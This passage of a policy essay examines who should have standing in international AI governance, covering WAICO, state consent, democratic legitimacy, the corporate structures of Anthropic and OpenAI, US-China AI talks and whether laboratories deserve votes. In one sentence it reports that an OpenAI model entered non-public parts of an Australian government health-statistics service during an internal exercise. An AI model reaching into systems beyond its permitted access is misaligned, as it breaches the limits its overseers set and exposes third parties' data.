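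Companies get no vote in WAICO, as the signed agreement leaves decisions to the Council. An opinion piece from the Chinese state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), had praised the planned organisation for including "corporate voting rights". In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, mentions observer status only for non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Magliveras notes, however, that WAICO can accept financial contributions from companies if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes.

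WAICO's supporters present it as an answer to the exclusion of poorer countries. In a speech in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), President Xi Jinping called its creation a response to the "call of the Global South". He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and an AI severe-weather warning system for 30 countries. The conference statement commits WAICO to equality and respect for sovereignty. CGTN adds that WAICO, unlike some Western-led processes, imposes no ideological preconditions.

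The last claim is true of the membership rules, and it is also what worries critics. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, one contributor argues that China built WAICO to normalise its alternative to rights-based AI governance. Another thinks it a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, because Chinese officials talk more about development. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will shape its standards or simply adopt China's. Most members have limited AI capabilities of their own, so adopting China's standards seems a real possibility.

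### Companies as speakers, agencies as borrowers

If standing comes from statehood, a company may be heard but cannot be a party. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied this distinction to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1952. The company had signed a concession with Iran in 1933, after the League of Nations helped settle a dispute. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between Britain and Iran, but the court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

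On this view, the United States would sign an AI incident treaty and then pass a law requiring American laboratories to report incidents. If it failed to enforce the law, other states would complain to Washington, not to the laboratory. The laboratory's engineers could comment on the draft and might even write much of it. States sometimes give companies stronger rights, as in investment treaties that let firms take governments to arbitration, but the view holds that states grant these rights and can withdraw them.

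Practice in AI forums is fairly close to this view. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still take the decisive part in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments, although the line between them and other participants may look blurred. Business has a single observer at the General Assembly, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). In *A seat for business at the UN General Assembly*, the ICC claims to bring in the voice of more than 45 million businesses, but none of them can vote there.

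Intergovernmental bodies can also have standing, but they get it from their member states. The constitution of the UN's food agency, FAO (1945), now admits regional organisations such as the EU, provided that sovereign states formed them and transferred powers to them. When the EU votes there, its member states do not. The nonbinding Pax Silica declaration has no such rule, so both the EU and Germany could sign it.

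An organization whose standing comes from its member states can still have rights against non-members. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff even from a non-member state, because it needed that right to do its work. WAICO might one day want its own role in UN talks, and Magliveras suggests that the UN could hardly leave it out of the Global Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules. On the statehood view, WAICO could certainly speak there, but giving it a vote would count its members twice, because they already have seats.

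### When the government has the seat and the people do not

In practice, a state's seat belongs to its government. Suppose a forum drafts a rule against using AI to track peaceful protesters. The governments most likely to oppose it are those whose citizens most need it, and each has a full vote. The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that states are not persons, and that their independence deserves respect only to the extent that it serves their people. Even where governments are elected, one vote per state gives citizens of small countries far more influence than citizens of large ones.

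The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that recognition can do harm because it lets whoever seizes power in a country borrow money and sell oil in its name, which makes a coup more rewarding. AI agreements could have a similar effect if they let a junta obtain chips and surveillance software on its country's behalf.

Defenders reply that citizens would fare worse with no seat at all. If Laos were excluded from AI talks, no better representative would replace its government, which is the only body that can request warnings about dangerous models or training for Lao engineers and then use them. Even rulers who care only about staying in power want hospitals and banks that can withstand a cyberattack, and an unelected government can still negotiate for things that benefit its citizens, such as flood warnings for farmers.

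The view that standing comes from statehood is persuasive where governments and their citizens want much the same thing, as they often do on access to technology and protection from accidents. It is much less persuasive on surveillance and censorship, where a government can use its seat to bargain for the freedom to do things its citizens would refuse. WAICO's agreement limits it to civilian AI, which excludes military uses but probably not policing.

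The reply also addresses only one alternative, taking the seat away. A forum could let every government keep its vote and also hear from exiles, trade unions or religious minorities. Strict defenders of sovereignty would object that someone has to choose which exiles to invite, and that this person would be no more impartial than a judge of regimes. But they have less reason to resist a more modest change, in which the forum accepts an unelected government's signature as a commitment by the state without treating it as evidence that the people agree. Peace, the protection of weak states and the lack of an impartial judge are reasons to deal with whoever governs, but they do not show that a government has internal legitimacy.

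## The view that a party must first be legitimate at home

If a seller does not own the house being sold, the sale is worthless, even if both sides were honest, made no threats, listened to each other and agreed on a reasonable price. People who put legitimacy at home first think AI talks can fail in the same way. Delegates who treat one another fairly may still bargain over things that belong to others, such as a worker's protection from surveillance. If those others never gave them that power, none of the delegates was entitled to make the agreement.

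*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, draws a related distinction. It describes a crisis of procedural legitimacy, in which affected people lack real influence over decisions about AI, and a crisis of structural legitimacy, in which a few companies, and even fewer people inside them, control the most advanced systems. Better meetings might ease the procedural crisis, but they would not change who controls the systems.

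### What a state's consent can pass on

In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, the American political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015) calls a decision process legitimate if it gives people a duty to comply with its decisions because of their source, whatever their content. Promising to meet a friend for lunch creates this kind of duty, because you had no duty to have lunch before you promised. States can create such duties by consenting to treaties. Christiano thinks their consent matters because states are still by far the best means people have of holding large institutions to account. If so, a state's consent should count only to the extent that its people control the state.

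He therefore changes the traditional doctrine of state consent in four ways. States must be highly representative of their people. Experts may help to make the rules, as long as they pursue the aims the states have set. The negotiation must be fair, which rules out fraud, force, and the pressure that rich or heavily armed states can apply. Finally, states have less freedom to refuse when an aim is morally mandatory, such as keeping the peace or avoiding environmental catastrophe.

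Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, argues that a state may decline a treaty if it doubts in good faith that the treaty will work and proposes a feasible alternative. It may not decline in order to free-ride on other countries' efforts, or because of beliefs that 97% of well-informed scientists reject. AI is not on his list of mandatory aims, though one could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe belongs under international security. But experts disagree much more about AI risk than about the causes of climate change, so many refusals to join an AI treaty would probably count as reasonable.

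Martí, in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, calls this model a "fair democratic association of states". Fair talks among dictators would not qualify, and neither would a treaty that a rich democracy forced on a poor one. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sees one advantage over a worldwide vote when countries have very different stakes in an issue, because each can decide whether to join.

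Philip Pettit reaches a similar position from the idea of freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit argues that peoples with representative states should protect one another from domination by other states, multinational companies and international bodies, and should help less fortunate peoples get representative states too. An AI treaty could therefore protect an oppressive government from outsiders while leaving its people as unfree as before. Christiano and Pettit ask for more than Rawls, who would accept a government that consults its people without holding elections.

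The political theorists Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, agree that an illegitimate state's consent cannot make an institution legitimate, because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". They consider the reply that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones, but they think this protection does not justify giving tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states have more to fear from what strong states do outside institutions than inside them.

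But Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of democracies is enough either. A small democracy may have no real choice about joining a body such as the World Trade Organization, because it would lose too much by staying out. Officials also make many decisions that voters do not influence, and many of the people these bodies affect live outside democracies. A worldwide democracy could solve some of these problems, but the world has neither the institutions nor the shared political community to support one.

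Their test for global institutions therefore sets a lower standard than democracy. An institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, and there must be no feasible alternative that would bring much greater benefits. It must also follow its own rules and pursue its stated goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program failed badly on this point. It let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods, but more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

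The institution must also give outsiders the information they need to judge its performance and challenge its aims. If it refuses, they may presume it is illegitimate, much as a buyer would suspect a used-car seller who would not let a mechanic inspect the car.

None of these conditions prevents undemocratic states from joining, but their membership can be grounds for objection when it defeats the institution's purpose. Buchanan and Keohane mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, which notorious human rights abusers had discredited by joining. Libya chaired it in 2003.

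### Companies that nobody authorized

Political theorists have often hoped that non-state groups could make up for weak democratic control of global institutions. Campaign groups, for example, could bring citizens' concerns into international meetings and monitor the powerful. In 2024, Erman and Furendal, two political scientists at Stockholm University, asked in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* whether this could work for AI, where the most prominent non-state participants are companies. They start from the idea that governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a say on equal terms. Those people should therefore decide the goals of AI governance. If someone else chooses the goals, the governance is not democratic, even if its results are excellent.

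Erman and Furendal then distinguish three kinds of authority. Participants have *epistemic authority* if others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge, as when regulators rely on research papers from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They have *market authority* if their economic position lets them influence business and political decisions, as Microsoft's investments in AI arguably do. They have *moral authority* if their mission is to promote goals that people generally think are good. An example is AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for automated decisions to respect human rights.

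Having one of these kinds of authority does not make a participant a *democratic agent*, Erman and Furendal's term for one that decides on laws and policies for others because those people authorized it to. People can give this authorization directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or through a body they elected, as when member governments appoint the European Commission. A technology company in a negotiation represents only itself. Even if it surveyed a million users and argued faithfully for what they wanted, it would not be a democratic agent, because answering a survey does not give the company the right to decide for them.

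The company could, however, be an *agent of democracy*, one that strengthens values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion. It might publish its safety tests or support rules that let outsiders inspect its models. Erman and Furendal warn that such efforts may be "ethics washing", which companies use to win customers' trust. But even sincere efforts would not make the company a democratic agent, just as a newspaper does not gain a seat in parliament by exposing corruption.

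Non-state bodies can become democratic agents if states delegate authority to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think future AI treaties could give similar tasks to groups with moral authority, and possibly to some with epistemic authority, but they consider the prospects bleak for companies with market authority.

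The Red Cross example is awkward for a strict version of this view, because Stalin's Soviet Union was among the states that signed the Geneva Conventions in 1949. If the Red Cross is nonetheless a democratic agent, then an agent can have democratic authorization even when some of the states that authorized it are undemocratic. Leading AI laboratories have both epistemic and market authority, so a treaty that relied on their knowledge might also strengthen their market position.

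Hussain and Moriarty (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, make a different argument against giving companies equal seats. They agree with Palazzo and Scherer that politically active companies should answer to public deliberation, but disagree about what role companies should have in it. They distinguish a *functionary*, which carries out a task and answers to others for it, from a *supervising authority*, which holds functionaries to account. When companies help make policy in bodies such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber, they act as supervising authorities and so help supervise themselves.

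This argument would hold even if a forum could cancel out companies' power, because competition would still put them under constant pressure to make profits, and so to argue for profitable policies whether or not these served the common good. Hussain and Moriarty also deny that companies represent anyone politically, since people choose an employer mainly for reasons unrelated to politics. They would leave policymaking to groups that do represent people's political views.

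In talks on the incident registry, Hussain and Moriarty would presumably let a laboratory give evidence but make it leave before the others decided. Ministers also face pressure, because they want to win the next election, but it comes from the people they claim to represent, while a laboratory's comes from customers, investors and rivals. Hussain and Moriarty admit that campaign groups leave some legitimate interests unrepresented, so removing the companies would not guarantee that everyone else had a voice.

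### An entry condition or a discount

A forum could apply these ideas in two ways. It could make legitimacy at home an entry condition, so that a participant without enough of it could not vote or sign. Or it could let a lack of legitimacy limit what a participant may commit. Any participant with something relevant to commit could then sign, but its signature would cover only what it had the authority to promise.

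Buchanan and Keohane's test fits a discount better than an entry condition. They treat their main conditions as what Rawls calls "counting principles", so an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. They wrote this about institutions, but the same reasoning can be applied to delegates. Hussain and Moriarty's proposal is closer to an entry condition, at least for the part of the process where participants make policy.

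Diplomacy already uses a kind of discount. Many treaties bind a country only after it ratifies them, often with its legislature's approval, so a diplomat's signature is a limited promise. A broader discount would also solve the house-sale problem, because each party would promise only what it had a right to promise. The agreement might be smaller than the parties wanted, with gaps where nobody present had the necessary authority.

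### Four kinds of party

An elected government's negotiators may act without its legislature's approval. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents often make international agreements without seeking its consent. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, and later presidents withdrew, rejoined, and withdrew again.

American voters choose the president, who therefore has authority to direct government agencies, share information and set up an emergency channel with China. But a president has much less authority to promise that American laboratories will report incidents for the next 20 years, since that would take a law. This difference often has no effect under international law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot escape a treaty on the grounds that its negotiators broke domestic rules on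 making treaties, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was of fundamental importance. A forum using a discount could ask negotiators to declare at the start which promises still need a vote at home.

China's legislature ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, so China formally obtained the kind of legislative approval that American presidents often skip. But Chinese citizens directly elect only the lowest levels of the people's congresses and cannot vote the Communist Party out. The ratification may reassure other members that China will keep its promises, but it does little to show that the Chinese people authorized those promises.

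If a one-party state's standing is discounted, the promises it may make should depend on who would bear the burden. An unelected government can reasonably promise to report accidents in its own laboratories or to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, because it mostly gives up its own freedom of action. It has a much weaker claim to bargain away its citizens' protections, such as limits on surveillance. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since citizens also pay for the reporting.

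Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to classify, because each gives a body with a public mission some control over the business. At Anthropic, that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the company's certificate of incorporation, describes a board of seven. The trust elects four directors, though one of its seats was vacant in early October 2026. Common shareholders elect two, holders of voting preferred shares elect one, and the chief executive breaks ties. The trustees elect their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) adds that the trust can stop company decisions.

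Anthropic plans to change this structure when it sells shares to the public, and began that process in October by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust would still elect most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would gain control once enough founders had left.

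A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is a *public benefit corporation*, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Both organisations have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG*, the company's directors may consider only this mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The foundation can also halt the release of a model and has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring.

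However, the foundation and the company have had largely the same directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports one exception at the time of the restructuring: Zico Kolter, who leads the safety and security committee, sat only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that two chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, would join both boards. It also announced that it had appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board and that he would have a non-voting observer's role on the company's.

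These arrangements partly answer Hussain and Moriarty. Trustees who own no shares, or directors who must ignore shareholders' returns, have less reason to argue for whatever is most profitable. But OpenAI's rule covers only safety and security, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that Anthropic's sale of shares will bring new pressure for profits.

These arrangements do not resolve Erman and Furendal's objection. Both companies aim to benefit humanity, but most people had no part in choosing their trustees or directors and cannot remove them. Perhaps the closest thing to public control is the role of California's attorney general, whom only that state's voters elect. Each laboratory can therefore still make promises only on its own behalf, and other parties would want to know whether the founders, the trust or the foundation could reverse them.

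A UN agency has a mandate from its member states, but on Erman and Furendal's account, only those with elected governments could pass on democratic authority, which weakens that mandate. When the ITU's member states elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin secretary-general in 2022, with 139 of 172 votes, each state's vote counted the same whether or not its government was elected.

Buchanan and Keohane's test is more useful here. If the ITU ran the incident registry, one could ask whether democracies continued to support it, whether it protected whistleblowers, and whether it did better than a network of national regulators. One should also ask to whom it was accountable. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Even if the ITU did well on all these questions, it could not commit its member states.

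### Objections to the test

The most obvious objection is that the test would exclude China, without which an agreement on frontier AI might achieve little. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, so the test would exclude about half of the world's states if it were a condition of entry. Some agreements, such as a promise among democracies not to export surveillance software, could work without the autocracies. But an incident registry would miss many cases if Chinese laboratories never reported to it, so it might fail Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of comparative benefit.

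A discount largely avoids this problem, since China could still sign. Christiano also accepts good results as one basis of legitimacy, so a registry that prevented serious accidents might have some legitimacy for people whose governments never consulted them.

Another objection, which defenders of sovereign equality also make, is that no neutral body could apply the test. A discount requires less of a judge, because nobody loses a seat, and much of it depends on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the legislature voted, who can dismiss the chief executive, and whether the agreement that governs the trust is public. The International Labour Organization already examines whether workers' and employers' delegates were properly chosen, so such checks are at least possible.

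Judging whether a legislature's vote meant anything is harder. Each government could decide for itself, without asking the forum for a ruling, but a powerful state could then judge a weak one harshly as an excuse to ignore its demands. A discount reduces the need for a neutral judge but does not remove it.

Few democracies would fully pass the test on AI, either. Voters rarely choose a government for its AI policy, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that voters' influence can become "merely nominal" by the end of the chain of delegation.

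This is a serious problem for an entry condition, which might exclude almost every party. It is a much smaller problem for a discount, because an elected government can strengthen its mandate without changing the political system. Its legislature can debate the negotiators' instructions and vote on the result, and voters can remove a government that ignores them. A one-party state or a laboratory could strengthen its mandate only by changing who controls it.

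But a stronger mandate would not help people abroad. Álvarez argues in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* that Christiano underestimates what international legitimacy requires of national democracies. Part of his criticism, as Christiano reports it, is that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens. Christiano accepts that rich democracies have often failed foreigners badly, but denies that this is inevitable. He points to protests against the Vietnam War, and to countries that give more foreign aid than the international target of 0.7% of GDP.

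Those examples show that voters can care about foreigners, but a government can be legitimate at home without considering them. An American government that consulted its voters closely about AI and jobs might bargain harder at the expense of Kenyans who label data for American companies. Those workers could not vote it out, and the better it represented Americans, the less it might be able to concede to Kenyans.

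## The view that standing follows from control over the technology

Some people think standing should follow control over the technology. They would give seats to whoever can build the most capable systems, or stop others from building them, because only these participants can carry out what they sign. Most governments that would pass a strict test of legitimacy at home have no frontier AI laboratory on their territory. Even with strong mandates, a treaty on frontier AI signed by all of these governments would change very little if the companies that build the technology ignored it.

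Companies have much of the control over AI technology. They developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The brief describes a gap in which "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes", and leaves solutions for later work. Defenders of this view would close the gap by making the companies full members of the forums that write the rules.

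Supporters of this view would justify these forums by output legitimacy, because even a small group could prevent accidents that would hurt people everywhere. Control is also easier to check than a mandate, since outsiders can count chips and test models without judging any country's constitution. Basing standing on control would also give Taiwan, which WAICO's rules exclude, a strong claim to a seat because of its chip factories.

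### The two-party version

In the simplest version of this view, only the United States and China need to take part in negotiations, because their companies build most of the leading models. Arms control offers a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers without waiting for countries that had none to agree.

At their September 2026 summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the channel for incidents and on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

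Economic officials have led the talks so far. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York just before the summit. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had their first exchange on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When a reporter asked in October whether senior officials would attend the new dialogue, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, suggested asking the department in charge.

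Neither government has announced a role for companies. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, attended the leaders' summits in May and September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but this gave him no standing in the dialogue. Bessent and He, who do not run any laboratories, have seats because their governments can regulate the people who do.

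The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. This description ran with an opinion piece in which Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If a separate session took place, neither government seems to have published its results.

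The main reported result came from Trump and Xi's hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, described in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That version might let a drone choose its own target in a minor operation. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

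EconoTimes reports that public statements also do not specify who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, had listed common risk grades and reporting deadlines as possible topics for the November dialogue.

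The dialogue is only a few months old, but it has not yet offered enough to support a view that justifies forums by their results. It hardly needs anyone else's consent as a promise between two governments about their own conduct. Other countries have a stronger complaint if the two governments decide which accidents are worth reporting. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI had the best information about the incident and Australia had the most direct interest in it, but neither has an announced role in the channel.

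The two governments also disagree about how far to extend such talks. Guo Jiakun, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, presented the dialogue as compatible with a central role for the UN. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Proposals that grade participation

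A forum can also give capable participants more standing without excluding everyone else. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed two tracks for the summits that began at Bletchley Park. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Countries could qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulations. Leading laboratories would also take part, as observers if membership were limited to countries.

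In Track 2, a wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The host would invite these countries, or a steering committee of Track 1 members would propose them. Track 1 countries would also choose where the summits took place. A Track 2 country could therefore discuss using AI in its clinics while others decided how to limit dangers that might also affect those clinics.

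Velasco and colleagues point to what the early summits achieved with a small group. At Seoul in 2024, leading companies from several regions made voluntary safety commitments, and governments got them to promise to present their risk management plans at the next summit, in Paris. This is good evidence for including companies in the summits but weaker evidence for giving them votes, because they made these commitments without a vote on the governments' own declaration.

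The proposal also considers more than capability. A country could qualify by regulating AI well, even if it built little. The summits would work regularly with the UN to increase their legitimacy, which would make little sense if capability and good results were enough.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Tech at the Table* (2026) proposes varying companies' participation according to their role. A company would take part for a stated reason, such as having technical knowledge that the forum lacks. Organisers would decide in advance what access the company would have, how they would use its information, and what it would be accountable for. The proposal also calls for reports that independent assessors can check, and for "structural accountability", so that a company's duties do not depend on its goodwill. The aim is to use companies' knowledge without letting their wealth determine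 their influence.

In talks on the incident registry, a laboratory might have the role of explaining how models fail. That role would require it to let an assessor inspect its logs but would give it no say over penalties.

The centre also surveyed 32 private-sector actors. A plurality, which may be less than half, thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes both for their own organisations and for the public. The centre accepts that the sample is too small to show what the private sector as a whole thinks, and companies that answer such surveys may be unusually open to regulation. The result still counts against the assumption that all companies oppose binding rules.

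### What the large developers ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five large developers. Most of these positions concern US regulation, and Microsoft's come mainly from a document it published in 2023.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block dangerous ones | Independent assessors; 15 days to report stolen model weights |
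| OpenAI | A federal centre tests models; no stated position on blocking them | Independent audits, incident reports and a public safety framework |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, which at first check whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | A regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing; annual transparency reports |
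| Meta | No review before release; government gets partly trained models and technical staff | No mention of external audits; cooperation with police on security incidents |

None of these positions amounts to a demand for a vote in international talks. Anthropic goes furthest on international rules: it wants global coordination around a standards-setting body that could slow or pause releases, and suggests a treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement. The standards-setting body, like the one proposed at the G7, could give its members considerable power, so its voting rules would matter. Meta discusses cooperation between laboratories and the US government but not international cooperation.

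Companies may ask for one thing in public and do another in private. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. The five also disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release, so no single company could represent the industry. Pielemeier and colleagues mention that some competitors have objected to the large companies' calls for regulation. A forum that gave seats only to the leading companies could let them write rules that smaller developers could not afford to follow.

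### What governments can make companies do

The case for giving companies seats depends partly on how much control they have. Chesterman stresses how much the companies decide, but also thinks that states still have strong powers over them. States can regulate markets, restrict supplies and impose costs. The United States, for example, has used export controls to limit who can buy the advanced chips that frontier models require. In November 2026 it tightened these controls again, without needing the consent of the chipmaker Nvidia, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

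These powers depend on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that included controls on some advanced models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, though it kept and adapted the controls on chips. By mid-2026 it had arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, but companies could choose whether to take part.

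Only a few governments have power over the development of AI, because the main suppliers of computing power and models operate from a few countries. Kenya, for example, can ban a chatbot but cannot stop a company abroad from training the next one. If standing strictly followed control, the United States and China would have more of it than most other governments, and arguably more than the laboratories, since a law can override a laboratory's decision.

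### From "indispensable" to "entitled"

The argument for giving laboratories equal standing runs roughly as follows.

1. An agreement on frontier AI will work only if the leading laboratories carry it out.
2. They will carry it out only if they have consented to it.
3. Anyone whose consent an agreement needs is entitled to decide on equal terms with the other parties.
4. So the leading laboratories are entitled to equal standing.

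The first premise is true of most important agreements, but the second is wrong because an agreement can depend on companies' compliance without needing their consent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then applied the limits to manufacturers through national law. DuPont, the largest producer, had helped by supporting limits the year before, but it did not need to sign the treaty.

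A defender could answer that AI is harder to regulate than refrigerants. Officials can measure how much of a chemical leaves a factory, but may not understand a new model without help from the people who trained it. A laboratory could also move some of its work abroad. These difficulties give laboratories bargaining power, and a government might reasonably offer them a vote in return for cooperation. But this would be a concession, and the government could withdraw it once it had enough engineers of its own.

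Even if the second premise were true, the third would not follow from it. Suppose only one surgeon in a country can perform a certain operation. The hospital cannot run its programme without her consent, and should listen carefully when she says how many patients she can treat. But this does not entitle her to an equal say in who is treated first. Her position more plausibly gives her duties, such as attending the planning meeting and disclosing her complication rate.

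Forums need AI laboratories' knowledge, so they have reason to require laboratories to attend, bring their records and answer questions. Forums also need their cooperation, which is a reason to let them object that a rule is unworkable, and then to require them to follow the rule that is adopted. None of this requires giving laboratories a vote, which they could use to lengthen the deadline for reporting their own accidents.

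Rewarding control with votes would also give governments that want more influence over AI safety a reason to build their own frontier models, which would add to the danger the talks were meant to reduce. Votes based on control would also work badly for models whose weights are public. A company that has released the weights cannot recall the copies, so its claim to a seat would weaken just as other countries had more need of its explanations.

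Unlike laboratories, governments have a claim to speak for their people, but their control over the technology gives them no extra right to decide for foreigners. The United States and China can stop most frontier training runs, so there is good reason to expect them to negotiate and to warn others when something goes wrong, but this power does not entitle them to decide how much risk Australian hospitals should bear.

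## The view that affected people must be represented at several levels at once

Australian patients and Kenyan data labellers can vote at home, but their governments have little say in many of the frontier AI decisions that affect these people. Multi-level theories of democracy hold that people need a say at every level where others decide for them. Most of these theories grew out of arguments about the EU, and they differ on what to add to national elections.

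### Many peoples instead of one

The American philosopher James Bohman wants to add a right to start a discussion. *Democratizing the Transnational Polity* (Bohman 2007) starts from Pettit's idea of domination but stresses the power to change other people's rights and duties. In his view, people are dominated if they live under such a power and have no effective way to influence its use.

Bohman's remedy is a "democratic minimum", each citizen's ability to initiate deliberation. Citizens must be able to put an item on an institution's agenda and to propose changes to the institution's own rules. Consultation falls short of this. Bohman objects that when a government like that of Rawls's Kazanistan consults people, it fixes in advance which reasons count. People who sent submissions to the UN Global Dialogue were somewhat better off, since they could give any reason they liked, but they still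 could not make governments negotiate about what they had raised.

Bohman thinks people can be represented at several levels without forming a single world people. *Democracy Across Borders* (2009), a review of his book of the same name, describes his shift from one people, or *demos* in Greek, to many overlapping *demoi*. Each *demos* would have its own networks of discussion, and together they would form a "public of publics". He doubts that campaign groups can stand in for these publics, because institutions can co-opt the groups that monitor them, and poor groups often end up answering to the richer ones that fund them.

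Francis Cheneval and Frank Schimmelfennig want something closer to a legislature. They defend *demoicracy*, a system in which several peoples govern together "but not as one". The phrase is Kalypso Nicolaïdis's, quoted in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union* (Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig 2015). *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU* (Cheneval and Schimmelfennig 2011) cites research in which fewer than 15% of EU residents saw themselves only or mainly as Europeans, while around 40% had an exclusively national identity. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig expect this pattern to last, so they would build democracy out of the existing peoples.

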